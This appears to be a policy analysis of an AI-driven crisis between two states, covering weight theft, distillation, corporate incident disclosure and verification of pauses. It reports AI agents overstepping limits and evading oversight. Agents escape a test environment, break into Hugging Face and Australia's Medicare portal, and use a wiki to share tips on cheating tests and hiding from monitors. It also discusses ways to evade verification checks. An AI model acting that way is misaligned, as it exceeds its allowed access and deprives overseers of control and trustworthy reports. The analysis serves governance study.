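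The next step is to vary the assumptions that could decide the result in advance. Designers could run the same crisis with an intelligence explosion that takes six weeks, one that takes two years, and none at all. They could also vary how much the second-placed state keeps. If players attacked in every version, the finding would not depend on a belief in sudden takeoff. If they attacked only when the explosion was fast and the winner took everything, governments would know which beliefs made the crisis dangerous. Tecott suggests that umpires base their rulings on models of military operations. In an AI game, umpires could publish a similar model of how long each kind of sabotage would delay a project, so that critics could substitute their own numbers.

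Any claim about Chinese behaviour needs evidence from games with Chinese participants. Serving officials probably could not speak freely, but retired Chinese officers, scholars and engineers could play State B in half the runs, with Americans playing it in the other half. A large difference between the two groups would show how much earlier games relied on American guesses. Chinese players might still follow the official line when foreigners were watching, so Chinese organisers should hold some runs in China.

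Organisers should list every run in a public register, including those in which players rejected the scenario, little happened or the organisers made a mistake. It takes about 60 runs to estimate an attack rate of around 20 percent to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 to estimate it to within 5 points. Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, so 60 games on that scale would take one person working full time about 30 years.

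Shorter games can be run many times with many players. Thousands of people have already played an online nuclear game over hundreds of sessions, and Panda and Reddie think AI could cut costs further by drafting scenario updates and sorting notes while people make the decisions. Researchers could measure how often players attack in different versions of such a game, then run the versions with the most attacks with a few groups of senior officials, who would have several days to play and time afterwards to explain their choices.

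## Stolen model weights as the start of a crisis

Stolen weights set off the confrontation in the story *AI 2027*, and theft was common in the game Intelligence Rising, but stories and games can't show how often governments steal AI or how a victim would respond. Court cases, official accusations and sanctions offer some evidence on both points.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

Weights are valuable because they contain the results of a very expensive training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, someone who copies the weights needs only enough chips and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is a small amount of information, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

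Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without its owner's safeguards or monitoring. The thief can also search the stolen copy for inputs that make the model malfunction, and try them on the owner's copies. If State A stole the model that State B used to defend its networks, State B could no longer fully trust those defences.

Stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the training data, the training code or the people who know how to build the next model. The thief's supply of chips also limits how many copies of the model can run at once. That limit matters most in an intelligence explosion, because the copies do the research.

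A thief might steal research methods instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these methods. Stolen weights soon become outdated, but a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it doesn't require breaking in to steal the model's weights. The new model imitates the original but may lack some of its abilities. Researchers often use distillation legitimately, but American AI companies forbid competitors to copy their models this way.

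| What the rival takes | What it still needs | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips, and the ability to build a successor | A very large transfer of data |
| Methods | Chips, data and a training run | Possibly nothing |
| Outputs, for distillation | Chips, a model of its own to train and continued access | Unusual patterns of use |

State B can prevent distillation of its most advanced model by not releasing it. If the project described in State A's report is secret, State A would have to steal its weights or methods.

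### The public record to December 2026

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

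The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved chips and data centres. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023 while setting up a company in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official said in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

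In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

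Accusations of distillation involve many more people. According to the online journal Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious on its own. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. In April, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing, the White House made the accusation reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

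On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. They said, for example, that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

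Some of the agencies' dates do not fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the company could not have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025.

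China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day as "unfounded" and said the country's progress came from its own work. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that four of the companies did not immediately respond. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

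Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models. Distillation tends to keep an imitator behind the model it copies, but it can also keep the gap small. If American companies stopped it, China might fall further behind, and its leaders would have more reason to fear an American breakthrough.

### How well companies protect weights

Current standards for protecting weights come from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

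1. Amateurs
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Routine operations by the most capable states
5. The highest-priority operations of those states

Level 5 is the relevant level in State A's crisis because a rival's most advanced model would be a top target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, tries to turn that level into detailed requirements, but describes level 5 only as security that could plausibly defeat an attack on such a target. RAND's lead researcher has since called for a national effort to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress.

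Companies say little in public about the level they have reached, and a speaker in a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, could offer only a personal estimate. In September the American government gave companies advice that mostly concerned distillation. It told them to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could make a copied model worse, but they could also mislead a foreign government using the same access to judge how far American AI had advanced.

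A secret project has no customers, which makes it easier to protect by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. If State B set the limit at one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model over the network would take 23 days. An insider with a portable drive could avoid that limit, and the experts RAND interviewed generally considered insiders a major risk.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that existing technology is enough to build very secure sites for running models if users accept limited connections and fixed software. Research is harder to protect because staff constantly change the software and discuss their results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting methods against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

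### How a theft changes the eight-week crisis

Suppose that State B is eight weeks from a breakthrough, and that State A has half as many chips and trails by 13 weeks of State B's ordinary progress. If AI does all the research, Cotra's simple model implies that State A works at half of State B's speed. State A then needs 42 weeks to reach the same breakthrough, 34 weeks more than State B.

Now suppose State A steals State B's best model today and takes two weeks to get it running. State A has then reached State B's present level, but it works at half State B's speed, so the remaining eight weeks of State B's work will take it 16 weeks. It reaches the breakthrough in week 18, ten weeks after State B. The theft has removed most of the gap, but ten weeks could still be too long if the explosion gave State B a decisive advantage within a month.

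The theft may make State A calmer because it narrows State B's lead. If the smaller gap cuts the chance that State B's success would be decisive from 30 to 10 percent, the illustrative 6 percent risk of exploitation falls to 2 percent. State A can also test the stolen model instead of guessing at its abilities. Even if the tests raise the chance that the report is right from 50 to 90 percent, the risk rises only to 3.6 percent.

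This calm may not last, because State B will soon have a better model and, if it discovers the theft, will probably close the route State A used. State A might then want to use its remaining access for sabotage before losing it.

The theft gives State B a deadline. State B can't retrieve every copy of the weights, but State A can't make much use of them without chips, so for about two weeks an attack on State A's data centres would keep the stolen model from running. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so State B could be at least as tempted as State A was. Washington might cause such a crisis itself, since CNAS wants it to prepare to steal Chinese AGI.

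State B also learns that State A has been inside its networks, but it may not know whether State A only copied the model or also tampered with the next training run. Checking would take time, and without a check State B would be relying on a model that State A might have corrupted.

A smaller lead could make a pause easier to agree on, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a laggard that catches up may no longer want to race while its rival pauses. But a government that has just caught its rival stealing will find it hard to trust that rival to pause.

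### What State B could do after discovering the theft

State B could accuse State A publicly. This would warn State B's companies and help it win support abroad, but it might also reveal how State B found the theft and make it harder for either government to back down. The American accusation in September did not immediately end diplomacy, since both governments still expected to discuss AI at a meeting of their leaders later that month. However, that dispute was about commercial copying, and neither side had said its survival was at stake.

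Expelling diplomats or suspected spies is quick but invites the same in return. In March 2018 the United States expelled 60 Russian officials over the poisoning of a former spy in England, and Russia expelled 60 Americans three days later. In an eight-week crisis, State B might expel the diplomats it needs for negotiations.

Sanctions are usually much too slow. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and the State Department did not sanction five Chinese entities tied to him until October 2026 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Retaliation can come sooner. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China restricted 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes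 the restrictions as a likely response to the list. Two such exchanges would take up half of the eight weeks and would not remove any copies of the model.

A cyberattack is the only one of these responses that could delay State A's use of the stolen weights. But State B would have to guess where the copies were, and State A might see an attack on its computing industry as far out of proportion to espionage.

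State B could also speed up its own programme. This wouldn't involve attacking anyone, but it would confirm State A's original fears, and State B might cut safety tests to save time. Tighter security would also make it harder to speed up, because restricting staff access and isolating computers slows research.

### Blaming the wrong culprit

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a testing environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). A similar delay would use up most of the two weeks State B has before State A gets the stolen model running.

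Ding's case shows how easily officials can mistake an employee's ambitions for a government's plan. His lawyer said he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury still convicted him of espionage, and the judge took almost seven months to overturn that part of the verdict. State B's leaders would have to decide much faster, and probably with less evidence.

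A private thief might also sell to a government. In February 2026, the first American sanctions under a law against trade-secret theft targeted a Russian broker and his companies, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). If State B found its model running in State A's data centres, it would still not know who had stolen the weights.

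A close resemblance between the two countries' models would not prove that anyone had stolen weights. If State B had released an earlier model, a company in State A could have distilled it and produced a model with similar quirks and mistakes. State B might then mistake the company's breach of the terms of use for theft and retaliate against State A's government.

Suppose State B's investigators think there is a 60 percent chance that State A's government ordered the theft, a 25 percent chance that criminals acted for money and a 15 percent chance that an employee acted alone. Retaliation would have a 40 percent chance of punishing a government that had not ordered the theft. Without knowing who was responsible, State B could still close the route the thief used, check its training run for tampering and question State A privately. It would need much better evidence before attacking State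 A's data centres.

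## AI companies as actors that governments do not fully control

Private companies develop most advanced AI, and they find out before any government how close a project is to a breakthrough. A company can decide on its own to announce a result, hide it, pause its work or deploy a model, and its employees can leak what it hides. In 2026, governments repeatedly learned of serious incidents late. If State B asked State A whether it had stolen the weights, State A's government might not know.

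### What Australia learned and when

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

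| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by now | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 84 |
| September 11 | Australian staff read the email | 85 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears | 93 |
| September 22 | OpenAI briefs officials | 96 |

Until that briefing, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the break-in, as long as State A's whole crisis, and then spent four more weeks investigating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to give a detailed account and admitted it should have shared preliminary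 findings sooner. Waiting for a complete account is reasonable after an ordinary software fault, but in a standoff an incomplete account on the first day would be much more useful than a complete one later.

The government was slow too. OpenAI's email offered a briefing, but the agency responsible for Medicare did not ask the company for details until September 22. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said Altman did not mention the breach. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies that its models had accessed, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

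Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real systems during tests, and these companies were no better at spotting such incidents as they happened. Anthropic found its cases only by auditing more than 140,000 test runs by hand after OpenAI's first disclosure, which concerned the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, said the models responsible for that break-in included an internal prototype and were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability. A government that had studied only OpenAI's public models could not have known what the prototype could do.

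### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI's agents also used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how independent researchers traced more than 15,000 edits to the agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while the company denied that its lawyers had done so.

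Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the one at Hugging Face, and one said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission, by contrast, received an incident report about the wiki, though the Commission would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The Commission can fine a developer that misleads its investigators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A foreign authority may therefore have a stronger right to information about an American company than Congress does.

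Outside experts may not fill this gap. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to roughly one week of events and a few days in its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. If State B's government relied on a similar review to answer State A's warning, it could unknowingly give State A false reassurance.

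Employees also have their own views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many people with inside knowledge want governments to have a way of slowing the work, though not that they would refuse to work during a crisis. One of them could be the source of State A's report, and an employee who leaked out of fear might give a more alarming account than the evidence justified.

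### How a company's accident could look like a state's attack

If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of an Australian agency, investigators would have found that an intruder using an American company's computers had tried several government websites, read configuration files and written a test file to a server, as an intelligence service preparing for sabotage might. For the first eight weeks, OpenAI could not have offered another explanation, because it did not know about the break-in. The American government would have known even less, and its denial would have sounded much like a false one.

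The true explanation for an intrusion might not convince anyone either. A company would have to say that its agent had broken into a foreign government's computers because it was looking for medical statistics and nobody had told it to stop. Marles gave Australians a similar account, and they had good reason to accept it, since Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had admitted the breach. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also blamed an OpenAI agent and did not accuse Washington. But Xinhua was reporting another country's incident after the facts were public, so its restraint is weak evidence of how Beijing would judge an intrusion into its own systems.

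Older, less comforting evidence comes from a 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's capabilities and American state power, treating what private firms could do as an extension of what the state could do. If a game-playing program from a London laboratory looked like American power, an AI that could do its own research surely would. However, the finding concerns military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and may not describe what China's leaders believe.

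Company leaders' statements encourage this reading. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". Four American developers have won Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million each. The military uses Claude for planning and cyber operations, so a Chinese analyst would be partly right to treat Anthropic as part of the American military effort, but wrong to conclude that the Pentagon could tell Anthropic what to do.

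### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

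Anthropic refused. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security while the other treated its product as essential to it. On February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The designation followed, though Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

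In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open nine months after the ultimatum.

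Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair concern, since State A's generals would not want to renegotiate a contract in the sixth week of a crisis. But the district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its two limits technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. So besides the government being unsure what the company is building, the company also can't tell a foreign power what the government is doing with its models.

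The dispute is also some evidence against the view that American companies are arms of the state, because few governments would stage a long public lawsuit to hide a partnership. But a suspicious rival might give more weight to the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and that by August the government was discussing sensitive uses of the company's Mythos model.

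### What each government can make its companies do

Washington's most direct way to influence an AI company is procurement, but this works only if the company wants the contract. The Defense Production Act is stronger because it lets the White House compel a domestic company to produce goods for national defence, as NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* explains. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, the two Democratic senators object to Hegseth's possible use of the act, saying Congress passed it to mobilise industry in emergencies, not for this purpose. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that made developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

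An eight-week crisis might give the government more power over the company. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want judges managing military AI during an active conflict. If courts took the same view of an emergency order, the company would have to obey during the crisis even if it won its case a year later. But an order can't make researchers do good work, and some might resign.

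Export controls let Washington restrict American companies' foreign sales, especially of chips, but do not cover research at home. Companies can also go further than the government requires. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies. Beijing could easily mistake that decision for a US government sanction.

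Reporting laws come mostly from US states. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require such reports within 72 hours. California also requires summaries of catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, but by default only every three months, so an intelligence explosion could begin and end between two reports. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not have covered OpenAI's incidents.

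China's government has more control over its developers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, large private companies contain Communist Party branches, and regulators review many AI services before the public can use them. Regulators can also act quickly. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due. Ant had no realistic prospect of reversing that decision in court, whereas Anthropic has sued to try to recover its contracts.

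The Chinese government's power over AI companies has limits that matter in a standoff. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which would include a secret model close to an intelligence explosion. Officials can demand such a model, but they first have to know that it exists and understand what it can do. Companies have reason to exaggerate their progress when they want state money and to understate it when they fear interference. The government also cannot recall model weights that a Chinese company has already published.

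### Whether closer state control would steady a crisis

A crisis would be less dangerous if each government could speak for its AI companies. Suppose State A warns State B in the second week about a company's AI project. State B's government can give a reliable answer within days if it can inspect the project and order it to stop, but if it has to negotiate with a company worried about its share price, the answer may come too late or be wrong. A government with control over the company could also prevent a sudden deployment or a boastful announcement at a dangerous moment.

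Government control of AI companies wouldn't guarantee consistent communication, however. In Australia, the news took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, and no company caused the delay. Government ownership also would not remove the problem that an AI may behave unpredictably. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, judges on the appeals court worried that Claude might behave in ways the military did not want.

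The opposing argument is that a takeover would confirm the rival's fears. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but an American takeover could change that. Suppose State A puts the chance that State B is close at 17 percent, as in the earlier example, and then learns that State B has seized its leading AI company. If governments would seize a company in 60 percent of cases where a project is close and 20 percent where it is not, State A should raise its estimate to about 38 percent. These figures are invented, but a takeover after a company's claim to have reached AGI, as in Two Moonshots, would be the same kind of evidence that a project is close.

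A takeover would also stop a government from blaming the company for a rogue AI agent. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private group's act if it directed or controlled that act. If an independent company's agent goes rogue and breaks into a foreign system, the government can apologise and offer to punish the company, which gives the victim a reason not to retaliate. If the government runs the laboratory, the break-in counts as its own act. Being able to blame a company helps China less, because many American officials already assume that Chinese companies do what the party wants.

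Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of control. To answer a warning, State B needs to know what its companies have and be able to stop them. It doesn't need to own them or put them under military command, which is what State A would find most alarming. A civilian agency with its own technical staff, a right to immediate reports and the legal power to halt a training run would provide most of the benefit. Timing matters just as much. State A would learn little about State B's progress if the agency were created years before anyone was close to a breakthrough, but if State B created it in the third week of the crisis, State A could reasonably take that as a sign that the report was true.

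## Pauses, inspections and promises as ways out of a standoff

Even if State B's government had the power to stop its leading AI project, State A would need evidence that it had done so. State B would have to show that its large training runs had stopped, that AI systems were not continuing the research, and that no hidden site had taken over the work. It would have only weeks to do this, and would probably ask State A for the same evidence in return.

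Large training runs are the easiest to check because they keep tens of thousands of chips busy in buildings that satellites can see. AI agents doing research are harder to detect, since from outside they look much like AI agents serving customers. Hidden sites are the hardest, since no number of inspections at known sites can rule them out.

### What each method can detect

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They conclude that the last three, which rely on people, could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the first three until research advances. Their study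 covers violations that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas State A is worried about the next eight weeks.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips hidden before the registry began | Partly |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
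| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Sites with their own generators | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the owner's description | Well-disguised work | Not reliably |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the machines are running | What running machines are computing | Yes |
| Repeating declared work | A false account of a training run | Work on chips nobody declared | Not yet |
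| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few, loyal staff | Yes |

### Checking known data centres

State B would first list its AI data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors could then count the chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing.

One proposed device would record a coded fingerprint and a time stamp for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the work it had declared produced the same traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design. Another approach is to infer the work from a chip's electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries this with measurements from one Nvidia model, the H200. A data centre with many kinds of chips, run by an owner trying to deceive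 the inspectors, would be a much harder test.

Inspectors could also rerun a randomly chosen part of a declared training run and compare the results. They would need computers that both governments trusted, which Baker and colleagues say still have to be built.

None of this shows whether a model is doing AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including software that scans everything users ask a model and everything it produces. AI companies already use such software to catch forbidden requests, but a user or the model itself could disguise the research. State B would also have to let a rival's software scan its citizens' conversations with AI. State B's AI might even help defeat the checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checks that can resist highly capable AI may be very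 difficult to build.

Switching the chips off is much simpler. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this wherever other checks were inadequate, and inspectors would confirm that the machines stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. In an eight-week crisis, it should probably be tried first. A shutdown stops chips from either training or running models. It also protects State B's secrets, because an inspector who checks only that machines are off doesn't need to see any code.

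The disadvantage is that shutting down those machines would harm everyone who uses them. State B could keep older models running for hospitals and banks at a few sites, but State A would have to accept that some of the chips there might be running research agents.

### Looking for hidden ones

Satellites can find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

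These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. It could use a disused mine or even the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a submerged site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Spies would have the best chance of finding such a site during construction, when they could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

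Counting chips gives a rough limit on what a state could hide. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, does most of the advanced packaging and only three companies make the memory they need. A registry started today would therefore track next year's chips well but do little to find chips that are already hidden.

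A secret project might not need many chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Testing whether a method works at full scale takes far more chips, which makes a project easier to notice.

Scher expects whistleblowers and spies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer AI researchers similar rewards, along with asylum for their families. But a project in which AI does most of the research needs fewer people, so fewer could report it. Whistleblowers would therefore be most useful before the stage that State A fears.

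### How quickly inspectors have arrived in past crises

On October 28, 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba under United Nations inspection. Fidel Castro refused to admit the inspectors, so Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, and American ships and aircraft counted them. Within two weeks of the agreement, all 42 known missiles had left. But this check missed about 100 smaller nuclear warheads, which the United States had not confirmed were there and which stayed on the island until December.

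North Korea reacted much worse to a demand for inspection. On February 9, 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that the North had hidden nuclear waste. The agency's board backed the demand on February 25 and gave the North a month to comply. Fifteen days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It agreed to freeze its programme twenty months after the first request, and the IAEA never carried out the inspection it had demanded.

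In Iraq in 2002, inspectors began work 19 days after the Security Council ordered their return. They could move that fast only because the United Nations had spent almost three years recruiting and training them. After 16 weeks they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and wanted several more months, but the United States invaded.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fastest rules on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, so the whole process can take about eight and a half days. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. Governments may have feared revealing their sources or looking foolish if the inspectors found nothing,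 and State A would have the same fears. Because the right has never been used, the convention also provides little evidence that a nuclear power would open its most secret laboratory on five days' notice.

No standing organisation exists to send AI inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as possible with today's technology, but quotes a judgement that the strictest audits, meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

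### Promises about what happens after the breakthrough

A pause is temporary, so State A would also want to know what State B will do if it eventually succeeds. Patell and Guest examine how a leading state could make a promise of restraint believable. They write about the United States reassuring its rivals, but the same reasoning applies to State B.

One possibility is a costly signal, an action expensive enough to reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. Suppose that an aggressive State B values dominating State A at 100, and that it pays 20 to show goodwill:

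| Kind of signal | Example | If it dominates State A | If it keeps its promise | Remaining temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, paid now | Destroying useful equipment | 80 | −20 | 100 |
| Instalment cost, paid later in any case | Funding a permanent joint institution | 80 | −20 | 100 |
| Tying hands, paid only if it breaks its word | Staking its reputation on a public promise | 80 | 0 | 80 |
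| Reducible cost, returned if it keeps its word | Leaving assets with a third party | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The first two signals don't reduce State B's temptation to break its promise, because it bears the loss whether or not it keeps its word. An aggressive government would accept a loss of 20 to avoid an attack, then dominate State A once it could. The last two signals reduce the temptation, but the penalty would have to exceed 100 to remove it. Patell and Guest think leaving assets with a third party would work better than staking a reputation, because voters might not punish a broken promise to an enemy and a dominant state might not care what other governments thought.

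Two problems weaken all these signals. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that powerful AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type-shift problem, is the familiar danger that State B's intentions will change as its power grows.

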